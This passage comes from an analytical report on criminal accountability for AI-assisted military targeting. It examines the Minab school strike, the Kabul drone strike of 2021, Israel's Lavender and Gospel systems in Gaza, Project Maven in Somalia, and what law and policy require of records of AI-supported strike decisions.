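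Another possibility is that software made the old entry seem more reliable. Lawyers, Guns & Money raises the question of whether AI-assisted mapping tools helped turn a decade-old misclassification into an approved strike. For example, a program might combine an old record labelled "naval building" with recent signals from the base next door and assign the building a high priority. A commander might take that priority as new evidence about the building, although nothing new supports the original label. She would then have much the same defence as the commander who trusted the score of 87.

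The reported expectation that Maven would flag stale data suggests a third role for the software, in which it contributed to the strike by not giving a warning. Relying on it for that warning is close to what Coco calls complacency. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on what the users' training and the system's manuals said Maven would check, and on whether the record's date was visible anyway. Palantir's reply does not settle this, because a company may have no responsibility for a record's accuracy and still have promised software that shows the record's age.

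If CNN's sources are right about the embedded warnings, however, software made the case easier to prove. Unlike a paper map, a digital platform can record that somebody saw a notice about the map's age and continued, provided it stored the notice and the user's response. Nobody outside the inquiry has established which of these versions applies to the school, so it is too early to call Minab an AI targeting error.

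### How the UN mission reached recklessness

The mission's reasoning begins with its finding that the school building was the "intended point of impact", which ruled out an errant missile or incidental damage from the attack on the base. The pattern of damage supports this, because two precise weapons hit the same building. If one Tomahawk in 50 went astray and the failures were independent, both missiles would go astray in only one of every 2,500 such strikes, and they would also have to hit the same school. A shared error in the coordinates could send both there, but that would raise the question of who supplied the coordinates and what that person thought was there.

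This finding contradicts the common account that the attackers meant to hit a nearby military target and miscalculated. *America's slaughter of Iran's innocents must have consequences*, an opinion column in The Standard, assumes that account. In the mission's view, the attackers hit their intended target, but it was a school.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. In a passage quoted by Lotz, they concluded that the United States had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective". They also noted that credible civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. A finding on those grounds would establish that the state breached IHL, but not that anyone had a guilty mind.

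The mission went further and said that the failure was "beyond mere negligence". Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, quotes the mission's finding that the United States had directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and had acted recklessly towards that possibility. The mission concluded that the United States had therefore "acted wilfully", using the word in the broad sense that the Galić judges adopted.

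The mission concluded in paragraph 126 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It noted in the same paragraph that the United States had not answered its questions and that the internal inquiry had not been published in full. The mission had also tried to meet American officials and received no response.

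The finding of awareness is the most important and the most open to challenge. The mission had no testimony from the people who made the decision, so it had to infer what they knew from the circumstances. There is a good argument for the inference. The building was beside a military site, the old record could have been wrong, and a recent satellite picture would have shown a separate compound with a football pitch. An armed force that regularly plans strikes knows that buildings change use. If it strikes one without checking again, the most natural explanation may be that it accepted the risk.

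The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* supports this reasoning. Gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the failure. A planner might have skipped the check because she believed a colleague had done it, or because she expected Maven to warn her. Either explanation could rebut the inference that she knowingly took a risk, but the state would still be in breach.

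Ynetnews reports that the mission found the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it sufficiently. This could change the inquiry, because it is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on an old database entry. If planners were following a particular person, somebody must have looked at recent information about the location, and an investigator would ask why it did not reveal the school. Nobody may have looked at such information if the building came from an old list. The evidence for the commander's presence warrants caution until the underlying intelligence is public.

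### The objections to the mission's analysis

In March, *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) asked whether the attack could be a war crime if the attackers did not know that the Revolutionary Guards' navy had stopped using the building years earlier. The mission later concluded that recklessness was enough for a war crime and that the United States had been reckless.

Two days after the report came out, Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) challenged that answer. It calls the war an act of aggression and says there is no doubt that American forces committed war crimes during it, but finds the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026) was more sympathetic in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* on 28 September, but still thought that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

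The choice of crime is one reason for doubt. An indiscriminate attack lacks a specific military objective, yet the mission's first finding is that American forces aimed the missiles at a specific building. If the planners honestly believed that the building was military, they chose a specific objective and were wrong about it. If they knew it was a school, the obvious crime is attacking a civilian object. The label "indiscriminate" fits best if they did not care what the building was, and a prosecutor would have to prove that indifference.

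The mission could reply that an attacker who takes an address from an old list, with no current reason to think it military, directs the missile at an address rather than at a military objective. That is persuasive if nobody made any judgement about the building, but less so if an analyst assessed it years ago and later planners accepted the assessment, because armies routinely rely on earlier assessments. It also matters how much time passed between the assessment and the strike, and how much the site had changed.

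The mental element is also a problem, because recklessness alone would not satisfy Additional Protocol I's version of this crime. The wording of paragraph 126 is closer to the broader customary crime that the ICRC describes. That wording makes sense for a state that is not party to the Protocol, but the conclusion then depends on the ICRC's reading of customary law, which a national court might not accept as a basis for punishing an individual.

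The mission's finding about Lamerd rests on different evidence, which in Rona's summary was the choice of a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. He describes the result as a disproportionate attack. The United States denies carrying out that strike. If US forces did carry it out, a planner who knew the missile's effects and where the nearby homes were would have had information about the harm before firing. At Minab, accurate missiles performed as planners expected, so the weapon is almost no evidence of what the planners knew about the building.

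### Whose recklessness?

The sentence about awareness has "the US" as its subject. States act through people, so for state responsibility it makes sense to combine what different officials knew or should have found out. Criminal guilt cannot be established by combining different people's knowledge. Suppose one analyst knew that the building had become a school but had no part in the strike, while a planner approved the strike without knowing about the change. The state had the information and launched the attack, but neither person took part in the strike with the knowledge that the crime requires.

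The leaks suggest this may be close to what happened. A surveillance tool had detected the changes, and an analyst's note was in an unconnected system. The prosecutor would have to determine whether that information reached anyone who could remove the school from the target list.

| Person to investigate | What the public accounts suggest | What a prosecutor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who left a note | Recorded something in a system that did not feed the targeting software | The wording of the note, and the names of those who read it |
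| An official who ignored the warnings | Knew that intelligence needed re-verification | Proof that a warning covered this entry, and the reason for going ahead |
| A planner who relied on Maven | Expected the software to flag stale data | What the planner saw on the screen, and what training had taught about its limits |
| The commander who approved the strike | Little about the individual decision | The target file shown to the commander, and any questions or doubts |
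| The crew that launched the missiles | Little about what they knew of the building | Anything beyond coordinates that told them what was there |

The official who ignored the warnings is the strongest suspect on present information, but much depends on how specific the warnings were. If the platform marked 400 entries as old, and 3 per cent of such entries had become civilian sites, an official who overrode all 400 warnings at once would expect about 12 wrong targets without knowing which they were. A warning that read "school: check imagery" would be far stronger evidence of the official's state of mind about Minab.

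Even the general warning could be serious evidence of recklessness, because recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified as well as on its size. A 3 per cent risk might be acceptable when troops are under fire and a check would take hours. It is much harder to justify for a strike on a fixed building on the first morning of a planned war, if a few minutes with a recent picture would probably have revealed the mistake. "Expediency" could mean that commanders had an operational reason not to wait, or only that checking was inconvenient. The records of the decision not to wait may matter more than anything Maven displayed.

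More senior officials could also be responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) urged investigators to ask whether those responsible had acted deliberately or recklessly, and what they knew or should have known about the school before and during the attack. An analysis on Lawfare argued that people who were reckless enough might be guilty of a war crime, and that the inquiry should examine whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm offices had helped make the attack possible. Those cuts may explain why nobody checked the building. But to convict the person who ordered them over this strike, a prosecutor would need to connect that decision to the attack and prove the state of mind that the charge requires.

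### Which courts could hear a case

The fact-finding mission cannot bring criminal charges, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out, but it can preserve evidence for a later court. A finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" could help justify an investigation, but a court would have to establish the identity and knowledge of each accused for itself. It would also need the original American records, or reliable witnesses who could explain them.

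American military courts have the clearest jurisdiction over the service members involved and the best access to the evidence. Lawyers, Guns & Money doubts that the known facts meet the Rome Statute's mental element. It sees a more realistic charge in Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers failure to obey orders and dereliction of duty. A prosecutor could try to show that an officer had a duty to re-verify the entry and neglected it, without having to prove that the officer knew children were inside. The Standard argues for involuntary manslaughter. That charge would reflect the deaths, but the prosecutor would have to prove culpable negligence and link the accused's conduct to the killings.

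A court-martial would not normally have jurisdiction over a civilian official in Washington. Civilian federal courts can try American nationals under the War Crimes Act, but that statute includes no general crime of launching a reckless attack. If the evidence shows only that an official knowingly accepted old data, the most suitable charges may therefore be available against uniformed officers but not against the civilians above them.

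The ICC would first need jurisdiction, and neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory by declaration, but it could not limit the investigation to its enemy's crimes. The same UN report accuses Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, so a declaration would expose Iran's own officials to investigation. The Security Council could also refer the situation to the court, but the United States could veto that.

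Even if the ICC obtained jurisdiction, the mission's finding would not meet the court's requirements for conviction. Its judges could consider the crime of intentionally attacking a building dedicated to education, but that requires awareness that the building is a school, not just awareness of a substantial risk that it is. A planner who admitted taking that risk could escape conviction there because the law does not cover it. If the planner had known about the school but the records were missing, the law would cover the conduct, but the case would fail for lack of evidence.

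Iranian courts could claim jurisdiction because the attack took place in Iran. They would struggle to obtain the suspects or the American files, and the mission's findings about unfair trials in Iran would weaken confidence in a conviction. Some other countries, including Germany, allow their courts to try war crimes committed abroad by foreigners. Those courts would face claims of immunity for official acts and would usually need the suspect to enter the country. The International Court of Justice could decide whether the United States owed reparation, but only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction over the dispute. It could not convict anyone.

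The UN Human Rights Council scheduled its discussion of the report for 21 September. By early December 2026, no criminal charge or disciplinary measure over the strike was publicly known, and the United States had not published its full inquiry. American prosecutors still have time, since military law generally allows five years to bring charges such as dereliction of duty. The United States already has the central evidence: the old target entry, the warnings, the launch times, and the interviews with those who prepared the strike.

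## What investigations in Gaza, Somalia and Kabul could establish

After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, Afghanistan, on 29 August 2021, an Air Force general's team questioned under oath the people involved and studied the video they had watched. Journalists who investigated Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza relied mainly on anonymous officers. A study of American strikes in Somalia could use only counts of strikes and deaths, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

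### Human error in Kabul

The strike came during the evacuation of Kabul airport, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians there. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that intelligence indicated another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Military personnel followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker with no ties to terrorist organisations.

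People, not an AI system, decided the driver was a threat. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), they believed the car had visited a place linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and had picked up cargo that might be explosives. They also saw a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used one to carry explosives. The missile killed ten people, seven of them children.

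Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the inquiry. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet on his findings, reports that his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual.

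The video is the hardest evidence to reconcile with that conclusion, because it showed at least one child two minutes before the launch. The operators missed the child. Said's team noticed the child on careful review, but he argued that even then the child's presence was not "100 percent obvious". To prove that an operator did see the child, a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a remark on the audio or a colleague's testimony.

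Said's finding of honest belief is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, because the full report is classified and its author served in the armed forces he was investigating. Documents that US Central Command later released to the New York Times show that early official statements were unreliable. The Washington Examiner reports that six of nine witnesses said they learned right after the strike that it might have killed civilians. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". What people learned twenty minutes after the launch is relevant to whether their superiors responded properly, but it cannot show what they intended before the launch.

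Baldor (2021) reported that December, in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, that nobody involved would be disciplined. Lt. Gen. Said had called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. No AI system chose the target in this case, but honest mistakes and divided responsibility still made it hard to hold anyone to account, as one would expect from Heller's argument.

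The interviews might have explained less if AI had been involved. Said's team could ask why somebody thought the computer bag was suspicious and judge whether the answer made sense. If software had matched the car's movements to a pattern and given it a score of 87, the witnesses could have explained only why they trusted the score. The team would have needed the system's records or its engineers to find out the reasons for the score.

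### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what the public knows about the Lavender system comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in Gaza described anonymously how the army used the system after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The reporters also obtained footage and slides from a lecture by the head of a military AI centre. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's reporting of them is not independent corroboration.

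Lavender's score works differently from the probability in the bakery example. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers begin with a small group of confirmed militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and any militants the army has not yet identified. The software scores each person by how closely he or she resembles the confirmed militants, using data such as phone locations, payments and family ties. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so they cannot directly show how often the system mistakes a civilian for a militant, and someone has to check a sample by hand to find out.

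According to Abraham, the army began letting officers adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, without examining the underlying intelligence. Intelligence staff had first checked several hundred of the people the system had selected and found that it had correctly identified about 90 per cent of them. At its peak, the system marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man.

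That check could not catch the mistakes that B. considered most common. They happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the system followed the phone to a new user whose voice was also male.

The Israeli military rejected this account. Its spokesperson denied that a kill list existed, called the systems "auxiliary tools" for officers, and said that an intelligence analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true if the written rules required a full check and some units stopped doing it. The analysts' work records would help settle the question. But the official account would make it harder for an officer to blame the software later, because an identifiable analyst would have judged the target lawful, and an investigator could ask that analyst why.

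Gospel proposes buildings rather than people, so it is closer than Lavender to the software in the bakery example, but Rehak says there is far less information about it. The public evidence on Lavender should not be treated as evidence about Gospel, because an error rate for identifying people does not measure how often another program mistakes a bakery for a workshop.

### What the policies say about knowledge

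A complete record of one of B.'s approvals would show a prosecutor that he heard a man's voice and accepted the target. His statements to Abraham would help both the prosecution and the defence. He said that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which sounds like honest reliance. He also said that he had "zero added value as a human", which suggests he knew his check was nearly useless. Neither remark shows what he knew about the particular man he approved as a target.

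The decision to adopt the lists is stronger evidence of intent because, if the officers' account is right, whoever made it knew that about one in ten of the people listed did not belong there. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 were listed by mistake. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, so the true number could have been between about 2,400 and 5,000. Even at the lower figure, the risk of wrongly listing someone would be far too large to dismiss as remote.

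A court would still have to ask what the sample measured. Abraham describes it as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he presents the errors as people outside its military wing. These tests differ because a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but would normally be a civilian. One source said the data used to train Lavender had included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample used a similarly broad definition, more than 10 per cent of the people on the lists were civilians.

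The error rate probably also rose when the army lowered the minimum score. B. said this happened on days when the unit ran out of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. This is better evidence of knowledge than the average error rate because it concerns a recognisable group. An officer who noticed that the lower setting was adding civil defence workers, and kept it, knew which kind of civilian the next list was likely to contain. The officer still wouldn't have known this about any particular person, so the evidence would help a prosecutor mainly where recklessness is enough.

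Decisions of this kind did not always come from the top. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. If one in ten had been wrongly identified, he exposed about 120 such people to attack in a day. The system's records could presumably show who added them and when, so an investigator looking for policy decisions should also look below the rank of general.

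The argument about error rates also covers only a small part of the civilian harm the officers described. They said the army usually attacked suspected militants at home, and that a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man arrived there. Another officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. Imagine 100 strikes on such houses in which everyone inside dies and one target in ten is misidentified. In the 90 houses with a real militant, 900 civilians die. In the other ten, all 11 people are civilians, which adds 110 deaths. Misidentification therefore accounts for about 11 per cent of the 1,010 civilian deaths. An officer cannot blame the other 900 on misidentification, because the software identified those targets correctly.

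The natural charge for those deaths is causing clearly excessive civilian harm, since the militant was the object of the attack. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. For a few senior commanders, it reportedly approved more than 100. An officer who applied such an allowance to a house he knew to be full could hardly deny knowing that civilians would die. Knowledge would be harder to prove for the first week, when, according to B., officers did not really count the people in each house.

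The prosecutor would also have to prove that the officer knew the harm was clearly excessive. The sources' remarks about the targets could matter more here than anything the software recorded. One called the junior men "garbage targets", and another said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people". Someone who says this has put a low value on the military advantage of killing them. A junior officer might reply that he only applied the number he was given and never weighed anything. The person who set the number could not make that argument, because choosing it meant deciding how many civilian deaths to accept for killing a junior militant. At the ICC, the judges would also have to classify the conflict as international for this charge to apply.

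More officers have since spoken in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and whose title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The film interviewed 24 intelligence officers, according to its website, NAZA Documentary. Reiff (2026), in *'NAZA' is a blistering indictment of Israel's deep moral rot*, describes one who said he oversaw airstrikes that he knew, from surveillance, would kill entire families. Investigators rarely get such an admission of knowledge. But he spoke anonymously, and a court would need to know his name, the date of a strike and which house it hit.

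The film *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) calls the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act". In ordinary speech, that fairly describes a strike on a militant's house known to contain a family, but a legal charge of attacking civilians would fit only if the family, and not the militant, was the target.

### What official inquiries on Gaza have found

The UN's commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory and Israel reached a much graver conclusion in September 2025, finding "on reasonable grounds" that Israeli authorities and forces had committed genocide, according to CBS News' *U.N. commission concludes Israel is committing genocide in Gaza*. The commission's chair, Navi Pillay, said there was clearly an intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza, ICTJ's *Gaza* (2025) reports. Israel's ambassador in Geneva dismissed the findings as "cherry-picked". In June 2026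 the commission found that Israeli forces had deliberately targeted and killed children, according to AFP's *Israel's 'deliberate targeting' of children part of ongoing Gaza 'genocide'* (2026). It repeated the genocide finding in October, according to AFP's *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026).

These findings concern the purpose of a campaign, so they cannot establish what B. knew during his 20 seconds, but they could change how a court interprets his superiors' decisions. If other evidence proved that a commander wanted to destroy the population, the same permissive allowance would look less like a bad judgement about proportionality and more like a means to that end. The software's error rate would then matter very little, because such a commander would not have been relying on Lavender to spare civilians.

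Israeli inquiries have sometimes quickly identified individuals they held responsible. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Within days, the military blamed a mistaken identification and breaches of its procedures, and dismissed two officers. An inquiry with equivalent access to Lavender's records could establish who approved the sample, who set the minimum score and who set the number of permitted deaths.

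### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars published the study jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. It used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and took the date of Maven's arrival from the journalist Katrina Manson. It had no testimony about individual approvals.

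| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), calls this a threefold rise in minimum deaths. Much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

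The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly a quarter of the time, if the strikes were independent of one another. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be chance, but it has other possible causes.

The most obvious other explanation for an increase in harm is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived in December 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. A month-by-month comparison might help separate the two causes. If harm rose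 as soon as the rules changed, Maven could not have caused that first increase. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be better, but the Pentagon has the information needed. The study calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is more persuasive against the claim that AI has made war safer for civilians. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the investigation found no evidence that introducing it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

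Even a perfect study showing that Maven caused the extra deaths would not prove intent, because it would measure the software's effect on the average strike rather than what any person knew or meant. Investigators would need to find out who knew that deaths had risen and continued the strikes. Nobody approving strikes in 2018 or 2019 could have learned of the rise from Airwars, which released its Somalia data in February 2020. The Intercept (2020) reported at the time that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids. An officer who believed that figure would have thought the campaign was remarkably safe for civilians.

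In 2019, however, Amnesty International took allegations of civilian deaths to the command, which answered that the dead were militants. Amnesty's adviser Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as he could tell, the command did not investigate on the ground, and that none of the 150 people Amnesty had interviewed had spoken to an official about the attacks. An officer who received Amnesty's allegations and did not follow them up would have a weaker claim to honest ignorance than one who saw only the official count.

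Remarks by the people who introduced the software may be better evidence of attitudes than the death toll is. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson also writes that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, although those figures are not specific to Somalia. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone chose Somalia because mistakes there would attract less attention, and what that person had heard about the models' accuracy.

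An October 2019 strike in Syria shows what a case about an individual decision would look like. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

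According to Shabibi, the software found a vehicle and a person decided to attack it. The case therefore depends on what the commander believed about the people inside, and why. If Maven only marked the shape of a truck, its output would be a poor reason for treating them as fighters. Radio recordings and the image on the screen could show whether anyone had a better reason.

### The cases compared, and the question of charges

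| | Kabul | Gaza | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investigator | US Air Force inspector general | Journalists from +972 and Local Call | Airwars and The Intercept |
| Evidence | Sworn interviews, video, intelligence and communications | Anonymous officers, lecture footage and slides | Records of alleged strikes and deaths, and Manson's reporting |
| Role of AI | People made the misidentification | Lavender reportedly chose people for attack, with little human checking | Maven was in use, but its part in each strike is unknown |
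| State of mind | Honest belief in a threat, on the inspector general's account | Reported knowledge of the error rate and of expected civilian deaths | None shown for any individual |
| Most useful missing evidence | The full classified report | The sample results and the orders setting scores and permitted deaths | A list of the strikes that used Maven, and what each commander saw |

None of these investigations was a criminal trial, and according to Bo, no court had held one over AI-enabled targeting by 2025. The ICC's arrest warrants of November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, dealt mainly with the denial of food, water and medicine to people in Gaza, according to the court's public summary. No charges over Minab are publicly known either.

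Secrecy makes such cases hard even to count, because a prosecutor can charge an officer over a strike without mentioning the software that proposed it. Secrecy can also hide AI's role until it is too late to prosecute. The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha attack only in 2026, from Manson's book. By then, the usual five-year limit for charging dereliction of duty had passed.

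## The duty to keep records of AI-supported strikes

Anyone who reopened the Barisha case would have to find out whether the US military still has the radio recordings and the image on Maven's screen. No treaty expressly required the military to keep either. Rules about military records come from international law, national statutes, defence ministries' orders to their staff, and voluntary declarations between governments. A minister cannot lawfully set aside a treaty or a statute. A ministry's order binds its staff, but the ministry can rewrite it or stop enforcing it. A voluntary declaration has no legal force.

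### What the law of war requires and what it implies

IHL contains some express duties to keep records. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must register prisoners of war and note the identity of enemy dead. Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which deals with unexploded bombs and shells, requires its parties, including the United States, to "record and retain information on the use of explosive ordnance" as far as practicable. Because the protocol is meant to help people clear the ground after a war, it covers where an attacker aimed and the type and number of munitions used. For the invented strike on the bakery, it covers the single bomb and the location, but not the score of 87 or the commander's reasons.

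A duty to record why someone chose a target would have to follow from more general duties. The duty to verify targets gives it some support. Verification does not in itself require a record of each decision, because an officer can check a building thoroughly and write nothing down. But an air force that never records its misidentified targets, such as a bakery listed as a workshop, cannot know how often its software is wrong or whether the mistakes cluster in files with old imagery. If it relies on that software for months without counting the errors, it can hardly claim to be doing everything feasible to verify its targets.

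The duty to investigate is a stronger basis for a duty to keep records. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The Geneva Conventions also oblige every state to search for people suspected of grave breaches. A state that wiped the target file after a suspicious strike would defeat both duties. Those duties therefore imply at least a duty to preserve existing records.

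A duty to create records before anything has gone wrong is harder to derive, because states wrote recording duties for prisoners, the dead and explosive ordnance, and could have written one for targeting decisions. They have also investigated strikes for decades by questioning witnesses. That method works less well when AI is involved, because witnesses like those in the Kabul inquiry can explain their own suspicions but not a program's score. If nobody stored the output, engineers might not be able to reproduce it on a later version of the model. Where software supplies the reason for an attack, the duty to investigate is therefore a good argument for storing what the software displayed. But this is an inference from the purpose of the law, and a state that rejected it could point out that the treaties contain no such duty.

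European states have a firmer duty under human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to life as requiring states to investigate deaths effectively, including by taking reasonable steps to secure evidence. *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) concerned an air strike near Kunduz in September 2009 that killed two sons of Abdul Hanan. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. German prosecutors closed the case after concluding that he had believed only insurgents were there. The court held that their investigation was adequate, partly because they could compare his account with recordings of the radio traffic and infrared images from the aircraft, which helped his case. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States or Israel.

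The most detailed practical guidance is the 2019 *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for the law of war and human rights. The guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that armed forces record their operations, because otherwise they may not notice that an incident needs investigating. The guidelines call for a criminal investigation when there are grounds to suspect a war crime, and allow an administrative one for other violations and for faulty procedures. The commander who never checked the file on the bakery might face only an administrative inquiry, but investigators would need the same log.

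### American statutes and Pentagon rules

The broadest American duty to keep such records comes from the Federal Records Act, a general recordkeeping law. It requires the head of every federal agency to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions, partly to protect the rights of people whom its activities directly affect. The Act covers the Pentagon, and a decision to bomb a building is surely important enough to document. But the Act does not define adequate documentation for a strike, and a victim's family cannot sue under it to recover a missing record. Compliance has been poor in the past. ProPublica and the Seattle Times reported in 2012 that dozens of US Army units had lost, destroyed or never kept field records from Iraq and Afghanistan.

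Congress came closer to a logging duty in the defence act for 2019. Section 936 called for a Pentagon policy on civilian casualties that included uniform standards for "accurately recording kinetic strikes". That wording covers the strike itself but may not cover the decision behind it. A database entry showing that a bomb hit a building at 14:10 would arguably meet that standard, even if nobody had stored the AI's score for the target or how long the analyst spent reviewing it.

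Later defence acts added duties to report to Congress. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report periodically on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These notices and reports help Congress follow policy and procurement, but the Pentagon does not have to explain in them why an officer attacked a particular building.

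*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes the main rule of the directive's 2012 version, which required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2023 revision kept that phrase. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it arguably does not cover a separate program that only proposes buildings to an analyst. Even where it applies, a design that allows human judgement does not show that anyone exercised it.

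The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also apply to decision support. Horvitz and colleagues quote the principle on responsibility, which requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. The "traceable" principle comes closer to recordkeeping. It calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". An engineer could follow it by documenting how the software turns data on trucks and phone signals into a score. Investigators could then learn how the system works in general, but not which version produced the score of 87 or what the analyst saw.

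The Pentagon's law of war directive also requires personnel to report incidents that may involve a war crime. Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, requires commands to assess reports that their operations harmed civilians, including reports from outside the government. The command examines whether the harm probably happened and what caused it. This assessment can produce evidence that a prosecutor later needs, although it is not meant to prove anyone's guilt.

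NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams by 90 per cent before the war with Iran. A US official said that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, had one staff member assigned to this work, and that military commands were paying for other analysts out of their own budgets. The war's first two weeks averaged almost 430 targets a day, so one person working a 12-hour shift would have had about 100 seconds for each.

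The teams had both prevented harm and produced evidence. NPR reports that they helped verify that targets were military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. A dated entry on such a list can show when the military learned that a building was a school, and an email asking a planner about the building can show that the planner had heard of it. If there were no staff to write either, an investigator can learn very little about what the planner knew from a file with no warnings in it. Cutting the staff does not repeal the instruction, but one person cannot do much to carry it out.

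### Britain, the European Union and voluntary commitments

Britain's main policy on the subject is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers how the ministry's teams plan, build, test and use AI, and makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical risks. Like the American principle on traceability, it mainly helps to show how an organisation assessed and approved a system. The ministry can discipline staff who ignore the policy, but breaching it is not a crime in itself.

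The Public Records Act 1958 requires British government departments to select records for permanent preservation and keep them safe, but it does not require a commander to record each decision. Records that do exist can still be lost. In 2022, the BBC reported that British special forces had permanently deleted an unknown quantity of data from a server before military police investigating killings in Afghanistan could examine it.

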